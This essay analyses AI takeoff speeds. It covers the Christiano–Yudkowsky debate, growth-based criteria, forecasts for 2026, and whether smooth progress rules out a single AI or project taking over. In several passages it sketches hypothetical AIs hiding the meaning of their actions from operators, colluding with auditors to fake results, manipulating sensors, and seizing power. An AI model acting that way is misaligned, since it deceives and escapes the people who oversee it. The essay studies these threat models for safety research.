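He then used the same reasoning against several arguments for a fast takeoff. One was that AI will improve itself. Christiano replied that before any AI is great at self-improvement, another will be mediocre at it. Another argument was that a developer could train a system for months and find at the end that it was powerful enough to take over the world. He replied that if someone could raise the money to train that system, it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to spend half as much six months earlier on one that would merely transform the world, because they would collect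 six months of absurd profits.

Another argument was that AI might suddenly cross a threshold of "universality", beyond which it could keep learning anything by itself. Christiano thought that if universality was so useful, designers would accept slower or more expensive systems to get it as early as possible, so the first universal systems would be weak. Similarly, he thought that by the time people dropped out of a process altogether, they would be adding only a little to its output, so their departure wouldn't suddenly remove a bottleneck.

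These replies are reasonable but not independent, because each depends on a slightly worse system being nearly as useful. Anyone who doubts this about AI in general will also doubt it about self-improvement and universality.

The most serious counterexample, which AI Impacts also had to answer, is that humans have gone to the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, although their brains are similar. If early AI is to later AI as chimpanzees are to humans, the slightly worse version will be almost useless.

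Christiano replied, as AI Impacts did, that evolution did not select chimps for usefulness, whereas engineers will try to make each AI as useful as they can. He thought a chimp-level AI built to be useful would look nothing like a chimp and would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in 2018.

He also argued that the jump in ability from chimps to humans is only limited evidence against smooth technological progress. Suppose someone who believes in smooth progress would have given, before looking at the evidence, a one-in-three chance that evolution would produce such a jump as a side effect. Then seeing the jump can at most triple the odds of the rival view relative to theirs. Yudkowsky objected that when people invent a specific theory to excuse the few awkward facts they have, its prior probability often isn't very high.

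Yudkowsky explained the gap by arguing that chimps lack general intelligence. Building a nuclear power station requires physics, chemistry, metallurgy and many other skills that no animal's ancestors ever needed. Natural selection shaped human brains for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals, yet those brains turned out to be able to do all of it. Since evolution works by adding a fairly small number of genes, he argued, some modest change to a chimp-like mind must open up a huge range of abilities at once. Christiano's reply explains why this change might have happened suddenly in evolution, but it doesn't show that engineers will reach it gradually.

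This seems right, but Yudkowsky also granted that the path should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for generality, and that gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments, was taking AI a little further in Christiano's direction. He said in 2021 that nobody had yet seen anything halfway between the shallow generality of existing systems and the human kind. The systems developers have built since then look rather like that halfway case, because they are useful for a wide range of intellectual work but still oddly bad at some of it. Chimps and humans show that a jump is possible, but AI has so far passed through much of the range between shallow and human generality.

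### 95% of the technology

Yudkowsky's other objections were about the step from technology to impact. He accused Christiano of repeatedly relying on the intuition that a precursor with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the impact, and he thought history was full of counterexamples. No earlier company with nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon, and no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% slower. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, added only a little new technology to earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in Go.

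Some of these examples are weaker than they look. Amazon's closest precursor was Amazon a few years earlier, when it was already selling a lot of books. Bitcoin had no successful predecessor, but it also started out worth almost nothing and grew over many years. So an invention can be sudden while its effect on the world is gradual, and Christiano needed only the effect to be gradual.

Yudkowsky had better examples of small improvements that change what it makes sense to do. An AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators has good reason to behave and wait, but if it improves by the last few percentage points and can hide everything, it can act. By contrast, cutting the time it takes to design a vaccine from a day to an hour makes hardly any difference, because most of the delay is in getting permission to sell it.

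Yudkowsky also thought that Christiano had misunderstood feedback. Christiano had written that AI would be mediocre at self-improvement before it was great at it. Yudkowsky answered that a nuclear reactor behaves completely differently at a neutron multiplication factor of 1.001 than at 0.999. This factor is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. At 0.999, a single fission leads to about 1,000 in total before the reaction dies out. At 1.001, the reaction keeps growing, and after 10,000 generations it is about 22,000 times as large as when it started. If AI self-improvement works the same way, a tiny improvement in design could turn a system whose gains die out into one whose gains keep growing.

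Christiano answered that people are already improving AI at a roughly measurable rate, and that AI's own contribution would be added to theirs. AI would therefore overtake human researchers when it was improving AI about as fast as they were. Its impact might then double in about a year rather than a few weeks. To him, expecting AI to be doubling its ability every ten seconds when it overtook human researchers seemed like expecting cultural evolution to have been infinitely fast when it overtook biological evolution.

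The reactor comparison can support him too. A reactor below the threshold doesn't go quiet if something keeps feeding it neutrons. It settles at a level of:

outside supply / (1 − multiplication factor)

This is ten times the outside supply when the factor is 0.9, a hundred times at 0.99 and a thousand times at 0.999. If human researchers are the outside supply, AI would greatly multiply their work before it could sustain progress by itself. But this only helps if AI spends a while just below the threshold. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, a company excited by a promising system gives it ten times as much computing power, which might take it from well below the threshold to well above it in a single step.

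Christiano argued that before any AI could "foom", or improve itself explosively, someone would have done the same with a worse system. If one AI could foom in a day, then years earlier there would have been one that could do it in a month, "so that would have been the one to foom". By this argument, the first takeoff is always about the slowest one possible. The argument assumes that the earlier developers would have known what they had and used it. Yudkowsky did not think people were that good at finding valuable things, and he expected the decisive system to be a strange prototype somewhat outside the area where most of the money was going.

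Christiano allowed for one exception. He thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to how good it was, and then one day became willing. This exception matters because a law, a security rule or a company's caution could bring it about. Technology that had improved smoothly would then have its effect all at once.

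Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find something to bet on. Christiano predicted that the value of Codex, OpenAI's new coding system, would start small and rise steadily, perhaps starting below $10 million a year and doubling every year. Yudkowsky said he had no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. Coding assistants did improve in many steps, as Christiano expected, but this hardly counts against Yudkowsky, because he had declined to predict anything else.

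Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing on a bet about economic growth. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year "before doom". Yudkowsky said that if this happened, and AI was plainly the cause, he would be relatively happy to say that Christiano's forecast was starting to come true. Yudkowsky himself expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. Christiano pointed out that this meant Yudkowsky couldn't win the bet until the world ended. They didn't settle the terms that night.

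### Whether output is the right thing to watch

If fast takeoffs in Christiano's sense had never happened, that would be some reason to expect a slow one. AI Impacts checked this in 2020 by searching estimates of world output, going back into prehistory, for any doubling that was not preceded by another doubling that took at most four times as long.

They found two cases in which output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and there is no record of its having doubled in 24,000 years or less before then. The second case is less certain because the records are sparse, but it coincides with the beginning of farming. The doubling in the 300 years after 1300 was nearly a third case. Output hadn't doubled in the 1,200 years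 just before, partly because it fell between 1100 and 1300, but it had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200.

The Industrial Revolution is not on the list, so the largest acceleration with reasonably good data was a slow takeoff. The shift to farming was probably a fast one, and it is one of very few changes that people compare with advanced AI, but the estimates for that period are little better than educated guesses. With so few cases, the history of growth gives only weak support to either side.

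A more basic worry is that the important events might happen before output changes at all. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) made the fullest case for this. Daniel Kokotajlo, also the corresponding author of the AI Impacts check, was most concerned about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Some AI abilities would lead to that point and some to economic growth, each after a delay. He saw no reason to assume that the abilities would arrive together or that the delays would be equal.

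He thought the point of no return could come first in several ways. AI may have to be cheaper than the people it replaces to speed up the whole economy, but a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might still become the power behind a political faction. New products also need factories, testing and customers, which may take longer than seizing power; Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI with bad aims might not need to seize power if it could persuade the authorities to keep ignoring the few people who wanted more safeguards.

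Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonialism. By 1700, Europeans directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity, and its growth didn't pick up much until about 1850. For many of the people Europeans conquered, the point of no return came long before that acceleration.

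This is a good reason not to wait for the growth figures, but it is weaker evidence that there would be no other signs, since the conquests took two centuries and involved many ships and soldiers. Kokotajlo himself warned against relying heavily on the comparison.

He also described two futures in which he thought Christiano's definition gave the wrong answer. In the first, new technology takes years to spread through the economy. Profitable AI is everywhere in the news, many projects are competing, and everyone is alarmed, but growth goes from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%. This counts as a fast takeoff under Christiano's definition. In the second, a government takes over its country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents, but it is too expensive to change the economy quickly, so output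 doubles in four years before it doubles in one. This counts as a slow takeoff, although people have already lost by then.

Kokotajlo later reported that Christiano still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return. Christiano thought AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could put one version to work in the months or years before a much better one arrived. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his mind. A commenter, Matthew Barnett, gave Kokotajlo further support from economic history, noting that technologies such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo required so much costly reorganisation that output could even fall at first.

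Output statistics can also understate large improvements in what AI can do. Suppose people spend half their money on things AI can make and half on things it can't. If the first half becomes ten times cheaper, a fixed basket of both costs 45% less, so the same money buys about 1.8 times as much. If it becomes ten thousand times cheaper, the same money buys only about twice as much. In practice statisticians update the basket, but a huge improvement might still look modest in the figures.

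Later writers have looked for measures closer to what AI can do. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* measures takeoff from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to the point where it could automate all of them. An AI counts even if the law forbids anyone to use it. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, the author gave about a 25% chance that takeoff would take less than a year and 50% that it would take less than three. This measure avoids Kokotajlo's problem with delays, but nobody can look up the share of tasks AI could automate, whereas governments have published growth figures for decades.

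### World growth in late 2026

The latest growth figures are ordinary. On 4 December 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.2% in 2026 and by 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). At 3.2% a year, output doubles in 22 years. The OECD said that investment in AI had boosted growth, and that wider and more intensive use of AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth. If output growth rose by the full 0.6 points, output would double in around 19 years.

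These figures don't favour Yudkowsky much. He expected growth to look like this right up to the end, but anyone who thinks takeoff hasn't started would expect the same. But the figures make Christiano's criterion harder to meet if powerful AI is close. If the OECD is right about 2027 and 2028, output can double over the four years to the end of 2030 only if it grows by about 37% in both 2029 and 2030. Some AI safety researchers now expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition because they think superintelligence is a few years away, which leaves weaker AI too little time to double the economy, even if AI itself improves smoothly.

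Economists who study AI mostly expect much less growth than that. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled three scenarios to 2030. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and growth reaches 15% a year. Even at that rate, output would take about five years to double.

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas think economic growth above 10% is extremely unlikely within the next ten to fifteen years, and consider 4–5% a more reasonable guess for advanced economies. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they wrote that AI's capabilities were already exploding, but they expected long and variable delays before this affected growth. They were answering people in the AI industry with very different expectations, including an Anthropic researcher who recommended planning for the economy to double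 every year in the 2030s.

Forecasters were divided too. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), a question on a public forecasting site, uses Christiano's exact criterion, and in April 2025 the 221 people who had answered it put the chance at 57%. On the same site, WilliamKiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020) asks only whether a four-year doubling will happen before 2050, and 92 forecasters put the chance at 43%. A slow takeoff by 2050 should not be likelier than a four-year doubling by 2050, since it would include one. Perhaps many people who answered the first question assumed that the economy would eventually double in a year, and forecast only whether a four-year doubling would come first.

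Moll and Imas's forecast makes that assumption look doubtful. If they are right, there may be neither a four-year nor a one-year doubling before about 2040. In that case, the takeoff would not yet count as slow or fast under Christiano's criterion, even if AI had by then become far more capable than people.

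## How the further claims were attached, 2018 to 2022

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) opens with an old disagreement among futurists about whether AGI will arrive as "a breakthrough within a small group", which Christiano called a fast takeoff, or as "a continuous acceleration distributed across the broader economy or a large firm", which he called a slow one. This first sentence links the speed of takeoff to the number of people involved, because it pairs a sudden breakthrough with a small group and a more gradual acceleration with the broader economy.

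Christiano allowed for the acceleration to happen inside a single large firm, and his criterion for a slow takeoff is about world output, whoever produces it. One company that rented its AI to every business on Earth could meet this criterion by doubling the world economy in four years and later in one. Someone who stopped reading before the criterion could easily take a slow takeoff to mean one with many developers.

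### What the 2018 texts claimed

Christiano argued at length that weaker AI would transform the world first, but he wrote less about warning. He said that incredibly powerful AI would emerge in a world where crazy things were already happening, and added in brackets that "probably everyone is already freaking out". He also thought that in a slow takeoff it would become obvious, well before humanity killed itself, that AI was going to transform the world. Researchers would have some time to try different approaches to safety, and policymakers would have time to understand and respond. But he immediately added that this would take only a few years in a rapidly changing world, so "we could easily drop the ball unless we prepare in advance".

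Christiano therefore expected people to have a chance to respond, though he thought they might waste it. Yudkowsky doubted that people would even be alarmed. In the discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he asked whether people would freak out about AI the way they had about Covid, when regulators stayed slow and rich countries stopped hurrying to build vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. He accused Christiano of imagining a public that behaved like effective altruists, members of a movement that already took AI risk seriously. Yudkowsky said this complaint was about the whole essay, not specifically about hard or soft takeoff. It applies equally to someone who accepts everything Christiano said about growth.

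AI Impacts linked discontinuities to power in a few lines near the top of its page. It wrote that a discontinuity "lends itself to" one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a single important "deployment" event, and other very sudden and surprising events. It added that the first two arguably "require some large discontinuity," and concluded that the importance of planning for them depends on how likely a discontinuity is.

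AI Impacts did not say that sudden and surprising events require a discontinuity, though this was the item on its list closest to the question of warning. The belief that smooth progress rules out nasty surprises therefore did not come from AI Impacts.

A day later, Grace (2018) introduced the page to the group's blog readers in *Will AI see sudden progress?* She opened by asking whether advanced AI would let a small group of people or AI systems take over the world. She found the long debate about this disappointing because it had changed few minds, and she hoped that a written list of the arguments would help. However, her list gave reasons to expect discontinuous progress, and readers had to work out for themselves how those reasons related to her opening question.

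Grace commented on the connection in one sentence. She thought that someone could take over the world "without a step change in anything" but that this seemed less likely, and she left the arguments for another time.

### Whether a takeover needs a jump

Grace's sentence is weaker than the one on the AI Impacts page, which matters because showing that there will be no jump rules out a decisive advantage only if the advantage requires a jump. If a jump just makes the advantage more likely, smooth progress lowers the chance by an amount that someone still has to estimate.

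The overall chance of a decisive advantage is:

P(advantage) = P(jump) × P(advantage if jump) + P(no jump) × P(advantage if no jump)

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a large jump, and a jump would give someone a decisive advantage 60% of the time. On the stricter view, a decisive advantage cannot arise without a jump, so its overall chance is 6%. Now suppose instead that there is a 20% chance of a decisive advantage even if no jump occurs. A jump still triples the danger, as Grace's "less likely" would suggest, but the overall chance is now 24%, and three-quarters of that comes from futures with smooth progress. These numbers are only illustrative, but whenever jumps are rare enough, most of the risk lies in the smooth futures unless the chance there is very close to zero.

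AI Impacts' advice about planning therefore depends on the stricter view. Its researchers had hedged that view with "arguably", and Grace had rejected it by the next day.

The phrase "some large discontinuity" also leaves unclear what has to jump. A takeover almost always involves a jump in one actor's power relative to everyone else's, because that is roughly what a takeover is. But AI Impacts' evidence that jumps are rare was about technical measures, and it is much less obvious that a takeover needs a jump in one of those. The argument seems convincing only if "discontinuity" changes its meaning halfway through.

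Neither version implies anything about whether people would get warning. A jump in the abilities of an early, weak AI might alarm people in time to help, and AI could improve smoothly in secret without alarming anyone.

### Readers' first reactions

Some readers already associated slow takeoff with safety. One commenter on Christiano's essay wrote that talk of a slow takeoff usually came with a vague sense that ordinary institutions could handle it, and found it more useful to imagine, as Christiano did, a world that weaker AI had already transformed. Another said that "slow takeoff" brought to mind science fiction in which human-level robots have been around for decades and society has had plenty of time to adapt, but noted that Christiano clearly didn't mean this.

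A third commenter accepted that a slow takeoff would produce several competing superintelligences, but thought this made it more dangerous in some ways. The commenter argued that in a fast takeoff, a well-intentioned AI only has to be strong enough to stop people from building a bad one. In a slow takeoff, it may have to compete with bad ones that are already running, while behaving safely. Christiano agreed that neither situation was strictly easier.

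One reader proposed replacing the single question about speed with two. How much of a lead would a team need for a decisive strategic advantage, and how much time would there be to solve the hard problems of alignment, meaning the problems of getting AI to pursue the aims people intend? The reader wanted answers to both in ordinary time and in economic doublings, where:

length in doublings = length in years / years the economy takes to double

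At present growth rates, a one-year lead lasts about one twenty-third of the time the economy takes to double. If the economy doubled every year, the same lead would last a whole doubling. So a lead that is short in calendar time might be very long relative to everything else that is happening.

The reader imagined Alice, who expects growth to accelerate and large AI projects to have big advantages, but thinks people will find AI fairly easy to control. Her view is "fast" on the question of leads and "slow" on one of the questions about alignment. Christiano agreed with separating the two, and said the question about alignment was a family of questions, each about how long people have after some event to finish some task. If people had adopted this scheme, much of the later confusion might not have arisen.

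### The claims in circulation

By September 2019, people were making these claims together. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) paraphrased a view he had heard on several occasions. Its proponents expected continuous growth across many projects, which would share their advances through trade and theft. They thought that technological jumps were very rare and that one project was very unlikely to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. They therefore rejected the picture Kokotajlo attributed to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in which one project builds one AI that improves itself and gains a decisive advantage. They argued that no project would gain such an advantage, because others would always be close behind and would form coalitions against the leader.

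Kokotajlo wrote that people who held this view "often cite Paul Christiano in support", and that he had recently heard Christiano say the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. Smooth progress is only one premise of the view Kokotajlo described. The point about out-innovating the world resembles Christiano's 2014 note, and the other premises depend on how companies, spies and governments behave. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution may have made these additions feel natural, because several countries industrialised and kept one another in check. But that is a fact about nineteenth-century Europe and doesn't follow from the growth rate.

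Kokotajlo was about to argue against this view, so his paraphrase might have been unfair to it, but other evidence suggests that it wasn't far off. Later in 2019, someone sympathetic to continuous takeoff listed misconceptions about it, based on ones the writer had come across. One was that continuous progress would prevent large differences in power. The writer's counterexample was the rifle, which improved gradually for decades while countries that could manufacture it dominated countries that couldn't.

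The same writer concluded that if each AI is only slightly better than the ones before it, developers can notice systems that are pursuing the wrong goals, shut them down, and use earlier AIs to monitor newer ones. A failure would then resemble a bad product launch, such as that of Windows Vista, more than a sudden takeover. This claim is much more specific than any AI Impacts made, and it depends on developers noticing the failure and being willing to switch the system off.

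In 2020, Kokotajlo proposed making the extra claims part of the definition of slow takeoff. He thought a takeoff should count as slower the more it met five conditions before the first major point of no return: there would be smaller failures to learn from, the important AIs would differ from one another, many more people would be worried, progress would be spread across many projects, and the world would already be strange. He reasoned that these were the things people cared about and that economic growth was only a stand-in for them.

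Kokotajlo knew that a future might meet some of the conditions and not others, and thought the new definition would encourage people to ask which ones it would meet. But the definition also makes it easier to argue in a circle. Under it, evidence that AI will improve smoothly, or that the economy will double in four years before it doubles in one, is no longer enough to show that takeoff will be slow. Someone who forgot that the definition had changed could cite Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff and conclude that there would be many projects and useful warnings.

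### Continuous but fast

Other writers tried to separate the claims by saying "continuous" instead of "slow", because progress can be very fast without ever jumping. Between 2014 and late 2018, for example, one kind of image-generating AI went from making crude black-and-white faces to nearly photorealistic ones. Researchers kept making small improvements and using more computing power, and no single project leapt far ahead.

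Sammy Martin made the fullest case for this distinction in 2020. The philosopher Will MacAskill had suggested the arguments for AI risk had changed almost completely, from Bostrom's intelligence explosion in a single system to Christiano's picture of many AIs gradually gaining power. Martin thought this exaggerated the change, because both sides expected extremely fast progress once AI surpassed people at research and disagreed about how much would happen beforehand. Christiano had said much the same in an interview. Garfinkel's *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020) made a related distinction between a "sudden emergence" of AGI and an "explosive aftermath" once it exists.

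Martin also thought that a decisive advantage was still possible under continuous progress if, for example, a very large research programme opened up a gap. A big enough discontinuity would make one dominant AI the expected outcome, while continuous progress would leave the outcome uncertain. This is close to Grace's position in 2018, and it does not support the claim that smooth progress rules out a single winner.

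Martin thought the duration of takeoff mattered more than its continuity. A commenter disagreed, at least about technical research. Some safety methods have a weaker AI supervise a slightly stronger one, which then supervises an even stronger one. A large jump in capability would break that chain, but a fast, smooth takeoff might not. The commenter conceded that duration might matter more for policy.

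Martin still partly linked smoothness to early failures, describing continuous takeoff as a claim that serious problems would appear before the period of explosive growth. Christiano's criterion doesn't require this, because an economy can double in four years without any serious AI failure. Martin added that the early problems might be bad enough to threaten humanity's existence, so seeing them early would not necessarily be good news.

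Another writer, who thanked Martin for help, distinguished between jumps, steep progress and short periods of calendar time, and asked how each would affect people's ability to see AGI coming. A jump might itself alert people, though perhaps too late. If progress was smooth and gradual over a long period, people might get used to each change and not notice the danger. Smoother progress could therefore give less warning, contrary to the usual expectation.

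### One table for four kinds of takeover

In 2021, Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven well-known stories about how AI might take over. They sorted the stories by whether AI's abilities jump suddenly, whether one AI or many take over, and what goals those AIs have. The first two questions give four combinations, and the seven stories covered all of them.

| | One AI takes over | Many AIs take over |
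|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | One system quickly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's | Several systems become superintelligent within months and divide the world between them |
| No sudden jump | One system buys more hardware, improves itself and pulls ahead of its competitors | Many systems spread through the economy, and people gradually lose control |

Four of the seven stories are in the bottom-right box, which combines smooth progress with many AIs, and each of the other three boxes has one. These are only the stories people chose to write, so the count doesn't show that smooth progress usually goes with many AIs. Clarke and Martin did think a faster takeoff would make it less likely that several AIs ended up with comparable power, but they were highly uncertain how much less likely.

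Their second question also differs from the one about developers, because thousands of AIs could take over together even if they were all copies of one company's model. Clarke and Martin listed the similarity of the AIs as a separate variable, but they were interested in its effect on whether the AIs would cooperate or fight. They called their first variable "speed" but defined it as a sudden jump beyond what past progress would suggest, so their scheme kept the old ambiguity it was meant to remove.

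Clarke and Martin thought the amount of warning people get depends a lot on the AIs' goals, and it differs between two of their gradual stories even though progress is equally smooth in both. In one, AIs try to make the world look good to the people supervising them. A factory's AI colludes with its auditors to report excellent results without any real revenue. People discover this, add more sensors and penalise collusion, and then feel safer than they should, because the AIs eventually learn to control what the sensors show. In the other story, AIs maximise production, and Clarke and Martin expected more obvious accidents because those AIs have less reason to keep people happy.

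### Alexander's summary

People still presented the claims together despite these distinctions. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) gave perhaps the clearest short version while explaining why the debate mattered. He wrote that in a slow takeoff, it would become obvious that a terrifying transformation was under way before the situation became apocalyptic. People would have time to test AIs slightly below human level and to get governments involved. Only a few big actors, such as the American and Chinese governments and perhaps companies like Google, would have much control over the result. In a fast takeoff, there would be little warning, and whoever had the first AI would control everything.

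Alexander presented all this as what slow and fast takeoff would mean, and did not argue separately for the warning or the spread of control. He also concluded that the slower a takeoff someone expects, the less they should worry about getting every technical detail right in advance, and the more they should work on influencing governments and companies. The passage does not include Christiano's remark about dropping the ball.

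Elsewhere in the same essay, Alexander described how smooth progress might give almost no warning. He imagined an AI whose IQ steadily triples every year but which people can measure only indirectly. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a third-rate journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Only about sixteen months separate those two years, because that is how long the AI takes to go from 15 to 66.

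Alexander ended with a caution from Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, who thought some people nodded along with Christiano as an excuse to believe in a rosier world. Raemon found a smooth takeoff potentially more frightening, because the situation might keep changing before anyone could carry out a plan. Alexander also reported a survey that asked readers to rate their views from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky). The median moved from 5 to 7 after the debate, but the result didn't show whether readers had changed their minds about jumps, the number of developers or the chance of warning.

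### Why people joined the claims

The word "slow" is part of the reason writers attached further claims to continuous takeoff. In *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, Raemon complained that people were still using the word seven years later for something that might arrive sooner than a "fast" takeoff, and feared that policymakers would confuse smoothness with timelines. Raemon preferred "smooth" and "sharp", but better words would probably not have prevented the problem. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had clearly defined takeoff speed as a length of time, and still connected it to warning and to the number of competitors. Writers who switched to "continuous" also kept attaching claims about early failures.

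Opposition to the same scenario explains more. Christiano's opening sentence, Grace's opening question and the view Kokotajlo paraphrased all start from something like the 2008 scenario of one system, a sudden jump and no warning. People who found that scenario implausible tended to adopt the opposite of all three parts, although that is only one of the seven other possible combinations.

A shared cause might give a reason to believe the package, which neither of these explanations does. Martin argued that progress is usually smooth when many people are working on a problem from different angles, because they find the small improvements between breakthroughs. When few people are trying, as with early aeroplanes, a small team can make several breakthroughs in a row and leap ahead. Christiano similarly dismissed AlphaGo as a precedent, arguing that too few people had been interested in AI to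 fill the gaps. He expected fewer such surprises once investors were spending trillions of dollars.

If this is right, smooth progress and many developers would often occur together because competition makes progress smooth. Citing smooth progress as the reason to expect competition would therefore reverse cause and effect. Smooth progress would still be some evidence of competition, but not conclusive, because a single rich company could also try every small improvement as soon as it was worth the money. Its AI would improve smoothly while everyone else's fell further behind.

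Competition also gives companies a reason to release weaker AI early, which supports the claim about wide use. Its effect on warnings is more mixed. Early release gives people more chances to see failures, but Clarke and Martin noted that competition can also push companies to keep deploying dangerous systems after failures occur.

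## From smooth progress to many developers near the frontier

The usual argument that smooth progress will leave many developers near the frontier has four steps:

1. No project makes a large jump in what its AI can do.
2. So the leading project is only slightly ahead of the next one.
3. So its rivals have systems that are nearly as good.
4. So the rivals, alone or together, can stop the leader from taking over.

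Even if large jumps are unlikely, the leader could still be far ahead, because a jump is measured against past progress and a lead is measured against rivals. Suppose two companies' AIs each improve by a point a month on some test, but one company started two years later. Neither company ever makes a jump, yet the leader is always 24 points ahead. Conversely, if someone published a much better method and five companies adopted it in the same week, the frontier would jump, but none of the five would gain a lead over the others.

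A small gap between the two best developers also doesn't mean that many developers are near the frontier. Two companies could stay close to each other for years while everyone else is far behind. So someone who expects many developers near the frontier has to believe three separate things: that the best AI will improve smoothly, that the second-best developer will be close behind the best, and that many others will be close behind those two.

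A short lead also matters more when progress is faster. Christiano has compared getting AGI 12 months early to getting aeroplanes 30 years early. A country that alone had aeroplanes from 1903 to 1933 would have gone from the Wright brothers' machine to fleets of bombers before any other country had flown a plane.

The last step also requires rivals with good AI to find out what the leader has, agree that it is dangerous, and act before the leader does. Two companies whose models get the same score on a test may still be very unequal if one has ten times as many computers to run its model.

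### Kokotajlo's 30-year lead

In 2019 Kokotajlo accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's picture of a change like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. He argued that even then there was at least a 30% chance that one project, or one AI, would become able to take over the world.

Kokotajlo began by rating countries as if they were chess players. In chess, a player with an Elo rating 400 points higher than an opponent's wins about 90% of the time. He thought that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country would have been at least 400 points ahead of the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the rest of the world if the whole country had been moved to 1910. He also considered the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, meaning roughly that one new ship could defeat all the old ones together.

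If a 30-year lead was enough in that period, he reasoned, the necessary lead gets shorter as progress gets faster:

lead needed = 30 years / speed-up

A project would need to be three years ahead at ten times the speed, but only 0.3 years ahead (less than four months) at a hundred times the speed. Kokotajlo thought technological leads of that length were already fairly common.

The historical example is a weak part of this argument. Kokotajlo said he was not a historian, and his imaginary Germany is 30 years ahead in everything, including steel, chemicals and engines. A company ahead only in AI would still buy chips and electricity from much the same suppliers as its rivals.

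To answer the objection that no project could out-innovate the rest of the world, Kokotajlo used a simple model in which each project discovers ideas and then either publishes or hoards them. Suppose nine projects each find 10 ideas a year and publish them all, while a tenth finds 12 and hoards them. The nine find 90 ideas in total, but the tenth can use those as well as its own, so it gains 102 ideas a year while each of the others gains 90.

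Christiano objected that most projects rely heavily on private innovations they get by trading with others. If the nine projects in the example licensed their ideas to each other and kept them from outsiders, each would still gain 90 ideas a year, while the hoarder would gain 12. Kokotajlo doubted that such a coalition would hold. To keep its ideas from leaking to the leader, the coalition would have to put a few people in charge of everything or be strong enough to cut the leader off from the world economy, in which case it could shut the leader down.

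They also disagreed about where AI progress comes from. Kokotajlo thought much of it came from rare, smart people talking face to face, so a coalition would struggle to share it. Christiano thought computing power, energy, data and other software mattered more, and that a project has to get most of those from the rest of the economy.

DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing something like a billion dollars a year, so Kokotajlo thought a leading project might live off its investors or parent company for about five years while keeping its best ideas to itself. A commenter replied that if AI was making the economy grow that fast, AI research would probably absorb at least a tenth of world output, and not even Google could pay for its share without some short-term profits. But the commenter also pointed out that a company can sell the use of its technology without revealing how it works,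 as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo added that a government could tax everyone else's AI to fund a secret project of its own.

These suggestions seem more realistic than five years of silence. The leading AI companies sell access to models whose inner workings they keep private, so they can earn money without sharing their ideas.

Kokotajlo also expected leaks and spying to happen only a little faster than they do now, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same. Even with spies in the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years to catch up. England failed to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but he thought entire economies leaked much more than AI projects.

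In the future Kokotajlo sketched, the leading companies stop publishing, and the front-runner's one-year lead shrinks to six months. He wrote that six months would by then be like 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution. But if progress was ten to a hundred times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, six months would be like five to 50 years. That would match the 30-year lead only if progress was at least 60 times faster.

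### The mistake in the argument

A few months later Kokotajlo noticed a more serious mistake, which he said none of the commenters had caught. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. The connection between them is:

clock-time lead = ideas the leader is ahead by / ideas the follower gains per year

Suppose the leader is 100 ideas ahead. If the follower gains 50 ideas a year, it needs two years to reach the leader's present position. If progress speeds up and the follower gains 500 ideas a year, the lead shrinks to about ten weeks, even without any leaks or theft.

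In his original argument, Kokotajlo assumed that a leader might still have a three-year lead, like those companies have today, when everything was moving ten times faster. He now thought that if the leader produced only a small part of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead at that speed would be almost as hard as extending one to 30 years during the twentieth century.

How far one project leads another depends on how much of their progress comes from public ideas. Kokotajlo compared two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. If both projects hoard everything, the distance between the cars grows as they speed up, but they are still three seconds apart when they reach full speed. Public ideas are like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind provides 90% of the acceleration, the distance between the cars grows slightly, but the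 gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

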